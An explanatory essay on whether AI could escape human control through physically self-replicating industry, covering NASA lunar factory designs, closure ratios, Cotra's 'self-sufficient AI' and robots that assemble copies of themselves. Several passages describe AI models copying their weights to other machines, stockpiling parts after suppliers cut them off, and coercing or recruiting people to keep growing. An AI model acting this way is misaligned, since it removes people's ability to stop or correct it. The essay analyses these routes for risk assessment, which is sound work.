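# Physical self-replication as a route to AI loss of control: how feasible is it?

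## What physical self-replication is and why it matters for AI risk

Physical self-replication happens when a machine, or a set of machines working together, makes a working copy of itself from materials and energy it obtains. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first theory of it after working on early electronic computers, and a 1980 summer study, published as NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), applied the idea to a factory on the Moon. It now also comes up in debates about AI risk, because some accounts of how AI could escape human control assume that AI systems would come to control mines, factories and robots that multiply without people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked whether AI systems could keep their power plants, chip factories and robots running, and make more of them, if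 every person died tomorrow.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety group Apollo Research, surveyed published definitions and found no agreed one. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, others only a sufficiently capable machine, and they differ on whether people could ever recover control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and focuses on AI systems that actively undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases in which people passively cede control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining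 it, if AI causes enough disruption.

None of these definitions mentions factories, but physical production matters because of the condition about regaining control. As long as an AI system depends on people for electricity, spare parts and chips, people can, at least in theory, stop it by withholding them. They could not stop an AI system this way if it made all of these itself. As Cotra notes, an AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself.

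### Copying programs and copying machines

Writers on AI use "self-replication" for two different things. Software self-replication is an AI copying its own program and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) onto other computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies the term when an AI agent, without human supervision, installs a complete working replica of itself on other machines, including its weights, application code and software environment. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which an agent with access to a file system copies the file that holds its weights and starts a second instance. The copy is exact and no harder to make than a copy of any other file of that size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports models that copied themselves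 to other machines.

The lunar factory in the NASA study, which exists only as a design, is an example of physical self-replication. Its machines would dig up lunar soil, refine it and use it to build a second factory able to do the same. By contrast, an AI that copies only its software adds no chips, transformers or cooling pumps, even if it makes a thousand copies. It can still get more out of existing hardware, for instance by distilling itself into smaller models so that more copies fit on each chip, but Cotra expects such savings to run out eventually, and growth beyond that point requires new equipment.

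Hintze argues against making too much of this dependence, because no known replicator builds itself from nothing. A virus relies on its host's whole metabolism, and humans must eat certain amino acids that their bodies cannot make. A language model that relies on computers it did not make is similar in this respect. This seems right about what should count as a replicator, or as alive, which is Hintze's subject. For loss of control, the important thing is who controls the supplies. Unlike the plants and animals that humans eat, the staff of a chip factory could choose to stop work.

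### A network, not a single robot

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), a NASA group's plan for industry on the Moon, avoids the word "self-replicator" because it is misleading. The paper uses the term for a system that keeps all its parts in one place and makes a complete second set before the next cycle begins. No business or industry works like that, and animal species reproduce only among a vast number of other species on which they depend. The plan therefore relies on specialised sites with transport between them, rather than on a robot that builds another robot. For example, one laboratory could house the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and send its chips to every site that assembles robots.

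The same holds for AI on Earth, where the network is far larger. To grow, according to Cotra, the AIs would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to house the chips and add power stations to run them. Each step depends on others that have no obvious connection to AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a published conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the interviewer Clara Collier remarked that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy, since somebody has to mine the ores and organise the freight. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over most of these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. If the robots turn out to be specialised, each step would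 need its own kind of machine.

A network of factories can reproduce itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes a short argument that the factories of the United States, taken as a system, can clearly make more factories, since that is how the existing ones were made. (The world's factories would be a safer example today, because the United States imports so many parts.) People run these factories, but Freitas and Merkle reply that a manufacturing economy that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. That definition is workable, but it leaves open the hard question for AI risk, which is how much the people contribute.

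### Closure and related terms

Engineers say a system has closure when it can supply everything needed to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information. The system must be able to shape materials in every way its own construction requires, power the work, and direct it. Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit had closure for making cars, which is easy to confuse with closure for copying itself. It took in iron ore, limestone, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines, quarries and plantations, and made nearly every part of the finished cars on site. To copy itself, it would have had to make the furnaces, presses and railway of a second Rouge.

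The closure ratio is the share of a system, by mass, number of parts or value, that the system can make for itself. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) outlines a design for a small spacecraft that could copy 70% of its own mass, using microchips brought from Earth for the copies. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. The first version of the RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print parts for more printers, could make half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), so it could copy less than half of the whole printer. Because chips weigh so little, a robot factory could reach 99% closure by mass and still be unable to make a working robot without chips from elsewhere.

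A vitamin part is a component that a self-replicating system cannot make and must get from outside. The name is an analogy with humans, who can reproduce but must get vitamin C from food, whereas most other vertebrates make their own. Microchips come first on most lists of vitamin parts, since producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Designers of space factories generally accept vitamin parts as a compromise and hope to need fewer of them later. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) argues that vitamin parts also have a safety benefit, because a replicator that depends on outside supplies is safer than one that can keep copying itself without them. People who make an AI's chips can limit its replication in the same way, by withholding the supply.

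Feedstock is what a replicator starts from, and it can be anything from raw ore to nearly finished modules. The NASA study gives an extreme example, in which a robot has "reproduced" after doing almost nothing, because it only had to insert a fuse into a second robot that was otherwise complete. Von Neumann's first model had a milder form of this weakness. Its machine was surrounded by spare parts and joined together the ones listed on its instruction tape, but those parts were supplied to it and were already fairly elaborate. A report that a machine has copied itself therefore means little unless we know what feedstock it used.

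The seed is the smallest initial set of equipment from which a self-replicating industry could grow. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) formally defines a seed as any subset of a colony of machines that can manufacture the whole colony, and points out that the best seed depends on whether the planner wants to save robots, mass, money or time. The NASA study assumed a seed of 100 tons. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that the team chose this figure partly because NASA could foreseeably launch that much to the Moon, and had not calculated it as a minimum. Metzger and colleagues' plan needs as little as 12 tons, landed over about 20 years, but its first machines cannot copy themselves and instead build cruder ones, and electronics keep coming from Earth until the lunar industry can make its own.

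Doubling time is the time a population of machines, or an industry, takes to double. Something that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives a doubling time of ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69/g. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of US industrial data revised in May 2026, arrives at a rate of 0.79 a year for an economy with robots and computers in place of workers and with its plants running around the clock. The doubling time is then 0.693/0.79, about 0.88 years, or ten and a half months. (Growth compounds within the year, so after twelve months this economy would be 2.2 times its original size, not 1.79 times.)

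The 0.79 is a von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. A related term, "industrial explosion", refers to rapidly accelerating physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls AI that has reached full closure "self-sufficient AI". She defines it as a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure behind them (the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry). The AIs must be able to keep multiplying until they approach hard physical limits, even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Equipment wears out, so they would have to run, repair and eventually replace all of it before they could grow at all. She offers the milestone as an alternative to "artificial general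 intelligence", a term so loose that people already disagree about whether existing models qualify.

The definition depends on how AI is deployed as well as on what it can do. Cotra imagines an AI that could run every part of its own supply chain, in a world where only human workers build and maintain power plants. If those workers died, the AI would know how to maintain the grid but might struggle to build the robots for the job in time, although she allows that it could find a creative solution. She considers this dependence on deployment a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, to work faster and cut costs.

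Lee does not expect automation to go that far so readily, because he thinks firms will find it cheaper to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or fixing it when it breaks. If he is right, an economy could become heavily automated and still stop working without people. This is one reason the two of them disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI could arrive.

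### Three levels of physical autonomy

Cotra describes self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests looking at weaker ones too. It is useful to distinguish three levels.

At the lowest level, AI supplies the plans and expertise and directs people who do the physical work. Cotra and Lee picture workers wearing head-mounted cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces, so that few of them need to be specialists. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of such an explosion. The options NASA's team considered in 1980 included the reverse arrangement, in which people on Earth would do much of the thinking and steer lunar machines by remote control. An AI at this level depends entirely on the workers' cooperation, which Lee hopes they would refuse.

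The next category is AI that still needs some people or imported parts. It ranges widely and includes a robot industry that makes everything except its chips, and one that also makes its chips but needs people for odd jobs in nearly automatic factories. Cotra would measure progress through this range by how many people an AI population still needs. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions, and she thinks it matters a great deal whether the figure is a million or a thousand, because an AI could coerce a thousand people or find that many willing defectors. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low while people are still needed, because the remaining tasks are scattered over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

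At the highest level, AI needs neither people nor imported parts. Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI. Forethought's later stages, fully autonomous robot factories and then nanotechnology, could both belong here, because they differ in technology and speed but not necessarily in how much they depend on people. It may be hard to tell when an industry has reached this level. Cotra thinks there will probably be a period when AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work and people still do a few tasks, with nobody sure how hard those people would be to replace.

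## Closure: how much of itself a factory can make

### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

A machine can build a copy of itself without containing a complete description of itself. A common argument against self-replicating machines is that they would need such a description, which, as part of the machine, would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's first model, which assembles supplied parts by following an instruction tape, avoids this regress because the tape only has to describe the machine's body, and the machine copies the tape without interpreting it. In the NASA study's account, this "kinematic machine" tests each part it picks up, throws it back if the tape calls for a different one, and otherwise joins it to the parts it has already assembled. Once it has built a second body, it copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches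 the new machine on.

Von Neumann left this model as an informal sketch. He based his formal proof on a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could carry out any computation and could build other patterns from instructions, including a copy of itself. Self-replication is therefore logically possible. But the proof does not cover how to make physical materials and parts, such as steel, acids and ball bearings, and the kinematic machine finds all its parts ready-made. A real self-replicating factory has to make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines.

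### Three tests, and why gaps multiply

A factory with closure in matter, energy and information still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it collects them itself. Closure can also be complete in one respect and partial or absent in another. If people on Earth steered a lunar factory that made all its own parts and power, the factory would have matter and energy closure but only partial information closure.

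The NASA team set three tests. A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of part it contains, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough to finish a copy in the time allowed. A design can pass the qualitative test and still be far too slow. For example, a lunar chemical plant could in principle extract all 84 elements that American industry commonly uses, but many of them are so rare in lunar soil that the team estimated one copy would take 100 to 1,000 years.

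The team's design procedure starts with a draft factory and a list of questions. Can the factory assemble all of its own machines? Can it make every part in those machines, extract every material in the parts, and mine every mineral that the materials come from? Other questions cover transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and power. Wherever the answer is no, the designer adds a machine or changes the design. But a new machine also needs parts, materials and power, so the designer goes through the list again. When no gaps remain, the designer repeats the procedure to remove capacity that the factory does not need.

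The chemistry of the lunar factory shows how one requirement can create others. The design uses hydrofluoric acid to separate the metals in lunar soil, which leaves them as fluoride salts. Turning these salts into metal takes sodium, which the factory must make in an electrolysis cell. The acid also attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, so the factory needs special carbon steel or a protective lining of wax or plastic. These all require carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. The fluorine in the acid comes from a mineral that the factory must first treat with sulphuric acid. On Earth, the usual catalysts for making sulphuric acid are platinum and vanadium compounds, which the Moon has very little of, but the factory can instead use iron oxide or powdered ceramic, both of which it can make.

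According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), a paper from the same summer study, the procedure ends if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one kind that the factory does not yet contain. Otherwise, the list grows forever. If the average, r, is below one and a draft design has 1,000 kinds of part, the final list has 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000/(1 − r) kinds. That is 2,000 kinds when r is 0.5 and 10,000 when r is 0.9.

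The list probably ends, because most machines consist of the same kinds of parts, such as shafts, motors and wiring, and one lathe can make shafts for all of them. Georg von Tiesenhausen, an engineer on the NASA team, and his colleague Wesley Darbro argued on these grounds that a finite set of machines can make every machine in the set. That seems right, but the set could still be enormous. Freitas and Zachary conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

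### The NASA lunar factory

The case for replication on the Moon rested on how much time it would save. In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells there from a 100-ton payload. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years and a self-replicating one less than 20. Four participants in the 1980 summer study then developed the idea into two main designs. Von Tiesenhausen's factory would build complete, separate copies of itself, while Robert Freitas's would grow outwards from a 100-tonne seed. Freitas's design is the one with detailed estimates of mass and power.

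After landing, the seed's robots would put up a temporary solar array, level the site and melt soil into basalt slabs for a circular floor 120 metres across. Unpacking would take a year. After that, the factory would have to make 100 tonnes of its own components every working year, using the eight subsystems below.

| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Lets mobile robots fix their position | 1 |
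| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, remove waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts, cuts and finishes parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Builds and mends machines | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Coordinates the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
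| Total | | 63–146 |

The power estimate runs from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The team chose the 100 tonnes and the one-year replication time in advance, then checked whether a plausible set of machines would fit. The range in the table includes 100 tonnes, so the estimates are loosely consistent with that target. The low figure for fabrication, 137 kilograms, cannot include the chip plant, which the study elsewhere estimates at 7 tonnes.

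The study's figure of about a million tonnes a year after ten years assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one, so that every copy starts working sooner. If each factory instead builds one copy per working year, there are 512 factories after ten working years (the first year is spent setting up), and together they make 51,200 tonnes a year. In the study's table, ten working years take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the lunar night.

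The team was most careful about raw materials. For each element, they calculated an extraction ratio, which is the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of product. The formula is R = O/(E × I), where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a factory that was half iron would need only about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply the iron. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was just 0.1% copper would need about 75 kilograms. Since the plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, the element that is scarcest relative to need sets the ratio for the whole factory.

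Freitas and Zachary calculate that a factory using the 84 elements of American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A simpler list of 28 elements lowers the ratio to 1,631, and the lunar design, which uses only 18, lowers it to 45. A 100-tonne copy would therefore take 298,400 tonnes of soil with the first list and 4,500 with the lunar design. All three reach 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14, so most of the digging goes towards the last tenth of the material. Freitas and Zachary conclude that importing the last 5 to 10% may be cheaper, and that a factory without imports should use as few rare elements as possible.

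Some of the margins were thin even with 18 elements. At an extraction ratio of 40, which the team used to plan the mining, a year's soil would yield hundreds of tonnes of iron and aluminium but at most 400 kilograms of carbon, 200 of hydrogen and 4 of boron. The team thought 4 kilograms of boron would be plenty, because the factory needs it only in traces for its chips. Hydrogen was the tightest constraint, since the acids and the water for plaster moulds both depend on it. (Scientists have since found ice at the lunar poles, which would ease this shortage.)

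The argument for parts is much weaker than the one for elements. Proving it would require listing every part in the seed, down to the screws, springs and gaskets, and showing that the factory could make each one in time. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours, and offers a plausibility argument instead. It argues that most machines on Earth consist of a few dozen familiar types of part, and that four processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) can probably make them all. If parts average 100 grams each, the seed would contain about a million of them, and the casting robot would have to produce a mould every 30 seconds or so for a year. The appendix judges this feasible because most parts are simple and the robot could reuse patterns. It does not cover electronics, and its figure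 for the mass of the chip plant comes from a personal communication.

Freitas and Merkle point out that the design was meant to reach 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. The team estimated that fully describing the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick today. The robots posed a harder problem, because the mining machines alone needed a movable camera and software that could recognise shapes, judge hazards and diagnose faults. The team acknowledged that such software was beyond the artificial intelligence of 1980.

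To test whether any of this would work, the team proposed four phases of experiments on Earth. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would then have to build another to show that it had inherited the ability. In the second, the robot would also build useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth, only ores and soil. NASA's new leadership decided not to fund the programme.

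### What 96% closure leaves to import

The NASA study, Freitas and Zachary, and Freitas and Merkle all mention closure of 90 to 96%. This range comes from preliminary studies of space manufacturing in 1979 and 1980, which concluded that plants on the Moon or in orbit could reach it in specific applications. None of those applications involved a plant copying itself, so the range is an estimate for a different kind of factory, and nobody has measured closure in a working replicator.

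Closure by mass is still useful for calculating how much a growing number of factories must import. At 96% closure by mass, a new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. George Friedman, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, noted that this would cut the mass shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. Growing from 1 factory to 1,024 takes ten doublings. The 1,023 new factories would need 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes of imports, compared with 102,300 tonnes if they all came from Earth.

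The imports still grow as fast as the number of factories. The first doubling needs 4 tonnes and the tenth needs 2,048. An eleventh would need 4,096, slightly more than the first ten combined. In general, n doublings require (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1) tonnes, where c is the closure ratio and M is the mass of one factory in tonnes. A higher closure ratio reduces 1 − c, but 2ⁿ − 1 still roughly doubles with each additional doubling. The formula also leaves out the imported parts that existing factories would need to replace worn ones.

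A stockpile helps less than one might expect. Suppose an AI system controlled one such factory and, before its suppliers cut it off, had stored 400 tonnes of the parts the factory could not make. It could build 100 more factories, which is between six and seven doublings. At 99.6% closure the same stock would be enough for 1,000, but that adds only about 3.3 doublings because growth is exponential. Once the stock runs out, growth stops until the system can make the missing parts or find another supplier.

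Measuring closure by mass also makes a design look closer to independence than it is, so 96% closure does not mean that 96% of the engineering is done. Frames, floors and casings are heavy and easy to make, while the missing 4% would include ball bearings, precision instruments and, most importantly, chips. The equipment for making chips far outweighs the chips themselves. A designer who wants to stop importing 4 tonnes of parts may have to add far more than 4 tonnes of machinery, which the factory must then also copy.

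### Later designs

Metzger and colleagues wanted to build industry on the Moon without launching heavy chip-making equipment or importing chips for ever. Their first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes and consists of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth control. This equipment can make only poor alloys, so the second generation is cruder and must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. They compare it to the machinery of the 1700s. With engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge, later generations would make the equivalent of the next two centuries' progress within a few decades. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in generation 3 to 95%, 99% and then 100% in generation 6.

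Those percentages are targets the team entered in its spreadsheet. The model therefore shows what would follow if the lunar industry became able to make its own chips on schedule, not whether it could. The model is more informative about speed. The main calculations assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial rate, each generation could take up to ten years to build the next, instead of two. The team suggests printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster. If the robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass landed from Earth would double from 41 to about 83 tonnes, unless the planners accepted a delay of six to eight years.

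Metzger and colleagues also modeled a lunar industry that never made its own chips. The mass that had to be launched from Earth rose exponentially, and they concluded that chips alone would become too expensive to send within a few decades.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a factory that is not fully autonomous. Remote operators on Earth would probably run it if it were on the Moon, and astronauts would run it anywhere farther away. The factory would make simple machines and parts from local materials and get most of its complicated machinery from Earth, including turbines and, at first, solar cells. Later, colonies would make nearly all of their own machinery. The paper notes that many industrial machines can produce their own mass in product within days. A steel plate rolling mill does so in two days, but it makes only plate and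 can't build another mill. Shubov estimates that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

The guided factory also imports human labor, which figures for mass leave out. If the factory doubled every year and kept the same ratio of operators to machines, it would need twice as many operators each year, just as it would need twice as many chips. Metzger and colleagues see the same problem with remote control and rely on increasingly autonomous robots to solve it.

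| Design | Starting mass | Closure | Growth | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 100 tonnes | 100% of materials, parts and energy, as a goal | One copy per working year | Possibly human direction |
| Metzger and colleagues, slow version | 7.7 tonnes, 12 in total | Rises to 100% | 156 tonnes and 60 robots after about 20 years | Electronics and human control until the last generations |
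| Metzger and colleagues, fast version | 7.7 tonnes, 41 in total | Rises to 100% | Up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots by generation 6 | As above |
| Shubov | Left as a design problem | Simple parts first, almost everything later | A large colony within two decades if it doubles in under a year | Complicated machinery and a growing team of operators |

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, aims to end imports much sooner. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* hypothesises that 3D printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic could be a universal method of construction, and starts from the materials the Moon can supply. In the wider plan, as summarised in Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*, robots mine the materials, solar energy powers the processing, and the printers enlarge the facility. *Lunar Demandite* gives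 a political reason for near-self-sufficiency, which is that settlers who rely on a supply chain from Earth cannot fully determine their own affairs. The hypothesis is attractive because one type of machine would replace many, which would shorten the list of parts. But a printer that can shape four materials passes only part of the qualitative test. It would also have to make its own motors, sensors and control circuits, and make them quickly enough.

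### National industry as an existence proof

All of these designs exist only on paper. Friedman at least points to a real example, arguing that American factories already reproduce themselves as a system. Freitas and Merkle accept this as an "existence proof" that complete closure in materials and energy is possible. Critics object that the system includes people and would soon end if those people stopped having children.

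Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day eliminate ageing, and that an economy of people who never reproduced could then continue indefinitely. This answers the objection as the critics put it, but the economy would still depend on people. In closure terms, people are a vitamin part, one that the industry needs but cannot make. That remains true even if the economy is called self-replicating regardless of who controls it, as Freitas and Merkle do.

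For information closure, Freitas and Merkle offer a separate existence proof: the many computer viruses that copy themselves without human direction. But neither viruses nor national industry makes up for what the other example lacks. Workers fit cables, clear jams and replace worn bearings as well as direct factories, so national industry does not show that machines alone can shape matter in all the necessary ways. A virus directs only the copying of a file onto a computer that somebody else built, which is far simpler than running a steelworks.

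Friedman's argument also establishes only that a system as large as a national economy is big enough for closure, not how small one could be. This is a serious limitation for lunar engineers, who must shrink an industry until rockets can carry its seed and must also remove most of the workers. An AI system on Earth would have an easier starting point, because it could use existing mines, mills and chip factories and would not have to fit them into 100 tonnes. It would still have to replace the people who work in them, which no national industry has done.

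## What self-replicating machines have been built

Engineers have built machines that copy themselves, but always from parts that people or ordinary factories had already made. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed judging such a machine by its *Rahmen*, or frame, meaning everything its surroundings must supply, including energy, raw materials, tools, prefabricated parts and instructions. The less a machine needs from its surroundings, the more autonomous it is. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, recounts that Zuse later began building an automatic assembly machine from standardised parts but gave up in 1974, apparently before it worked. His idea is still a good way to compare the machines that other people got working, starting with those that needed the most finished parts.

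### Replicators that start from finished parts

The simplest physical replicators are the wooden blocks that the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described in 1957. Shaking a tray of loose blocks does not join them. But if someone adds a pair that is already hooked together and shakes the tray, the pair's tilted shape pushes neighbouring blocks into position to hook together in the same way, and each new pair can do the same to others. The original pair provides only the arrangement, since all the parts are made beforehand and the person shaking the tray supplies all the energy.

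*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot that Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built from a stack of identical cubes. Each cube is about 10 centimetres wide and contains a motor, a microprocessor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication. A diagonal cut divides each cube into halves that swivel against each other, so the stack can bend. To start a copy, a four-cube robot bends over and sets its top cube on the table. It then picks up new cubes from two feeding stations and adds them to the first. A robot cannot reach over another one of its own height, so the unfinished copy helps by standing itself up. Replication takes about two and a half minutes and needs no human help except to refill the feeding stations. The robot draws electricity from contacts in the table. More complicated robots would be possible in principle, but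 Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reported that Lipson saw practical difficulties in using more cubes.

Gregory Chirikjian, who was building self-replicating robots at Johns Hopkins University, told Peter Weiss of *Science News* that the Cornell robot assembled complex starting materials in a trivial way. He said it would be more impressive to start with simple parts and end with something more complex. Lipson's own view allows for this criticism, since he describes self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings in Cornell's announcement of the work, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). The group gives the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest and badly in a desert. By that standard, the robot needs a very rich environment, because its surroundings must supply finished cubes, and making a cube is already most of the problem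 of making the robot.

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group published the newest demonstration in October 2026. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a module with two triangular halves, two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at each end. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make a seal. The parent crawls to loose modules and docks with them one at a time until it has enough for a copy. These modules then fold from a flat shape into a three-dimensional robot, and parent and copy move against each other until the magnets between them separate. A human operator steered the parent with three commands (step forward, turn left, turn right) and judged by eye whether each module had attached. The process worked once for each shape. The copies could move independently, but the group has not yet tested whether a copy can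 make another copy.

The 2026 robot was less autonomous than the 2005 cubes, but its task was harder. The cubes could follow a fixed sequence of rotations because new cubes always appeared in the same two places. The newer modules were scattered, and for now a person has to find them.

Zhang and colleagues also define a score for where the modules end up. If each robot has n modules, the score is the number of original modules still in the parent plus the number of new modules in the copy, divided by 2n. Their robots score 1 because the parent keeps all of its own modules. The Cornell robot would score lower because it starts the copy with one of its own cubes. The score depends only on which robot has which module, so a robot that manufactured its modules could not score higher than one that found them ready-made.

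Another Columbia project tests whether robots can grow and repair themselves by absorbing parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots made of Truss Links, motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and have magnets at both ends. Each link contains over $200 of materials. The rules allow the robots to receive help only from robots made of the same links, and to take in only energy and robot parts. The experiments used finished links with charged batteries, and a person controlled them from a keyboard.

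Six links joined into flat shapes and then folded into a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh link to use as a walking stick. The folding step needed a ledge to drop from and an obstacle to lean on, and the team spent 37 attempts adjusting the course and learning to steer. The seven-link robot could then help make others. Standing above a slot, it reached down and lifted a flat arrangement of links by one corner until they closed into a tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes and succeeded in three of the last ten attempts. The new tetrahedron was not quite a copy, because it had one link fewer than its helper.

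Wyder and colleagues simulated links that moved at random to see how likely these shapes were to form without an operator. Of 2,000 runs lasting 20 minutes each, 44.3% produced the flat six-link shape and none produced a tetrahedron. They argue that a tetrahedron would form eventually, so the links could grow even without control. That may be true, but it would probably be very slow, since none formed in 2,000 runs on a course designed for the purpose.

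The repair experiment has more practical relevance. A seven-link robot dropped a link whose battery had supposedly died and replaced it with another it had found. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, Lipson argues that robots must eventually learn to take care of themselves, because society cannot rely on people to maintain so many of them. If they did, people could no longer stop them by leaving them unrepaired.

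### Replicators that start from simpler parts

A group at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms builds robots from modules, such as a gripper, a wrist joint and an elbow joint, none of which is a robot by itself. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues calculated how much self-replication could speed up construction. When one robot builds a cube out of blocks, doubling the cube's width makes the job take 16 times as long, because there are 8 times as many blocks and each has to be carried about twice as far. If the robot first builds a fleet with as many robots as the cube is blocks wide, doubling the width makes the job take only 8 times as long. If some of the robots are also larger and can carry many blocks at once, the factor falls to 4. These calculations assume that supply stations never run out of blocks or robot modules.

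The robots in that paper could not reproduce because the magnets that joined their modules were too weak. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, a 2024 paper from the same laboratory, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder. The new robot picks up modules that a person places within reach and stacks them into a second robot. The second robot heats each joint to melt the solder, which takes about six minutes per joint, so soldering alone takes about 42 minutes for eight modules. The second robot needs a wired power supply once its first module is in place. Near the end of assembly, it moves itself into positions where the first robot can reach it.

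The two robots then worked together on a short beam that could hold one robot's weight. In a separate test, a robot walking back and forth along a row of blocks failed 7.1% of the time, mainly because it could not tell when a step had gone wrong. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the laboratory, told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous version was still years away. Even that version would only assemble modules, whose motors and circuit boards would still come from elsewhere.

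Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins wanted the original robot to do more of the work. Its definition, which Freitas and Merkle quote, requires a robot to assemble an exact, working copy of itself from passive components. This seems to rule out the Cornell cubes and the MIT robot, because in both cases the unfinished copy helps to build itself. The definition does not require simple parts, because even a finished motor is passive until someone switches it on. Freitas and Merkle also describe remote-controlled robots that could copy themselves, which eight groups of Johns Hopkins students worked on in spring 2002. The laboratory appears to have built the first mobile self-replicating robots out of LEGO.

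The group addressed this in 2007 with a robot that assembles a copy of itself from less complex parts. The group also proposed a measure of replication that counts the active elements in each part and the connections between parts, and compares the complexity of the parts with that of the whole robot. This is a reasonable way to make Chirikjian's objection to the cubes precise, though it measures only assembly and leaves out whether the robot can make the parts.

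The RepRap 3D printer, by contrast, makes parts from plastic filament, which is far less finished than a robot module, but it cannot assemble them. *RepRec Pick & Place Robots*, a page on the RepRap wiki, describes a companion robot that would assemble thumb-sized printed parts, but this robot is only a concept. For now, the parts are assembled by people or by factories that people built.

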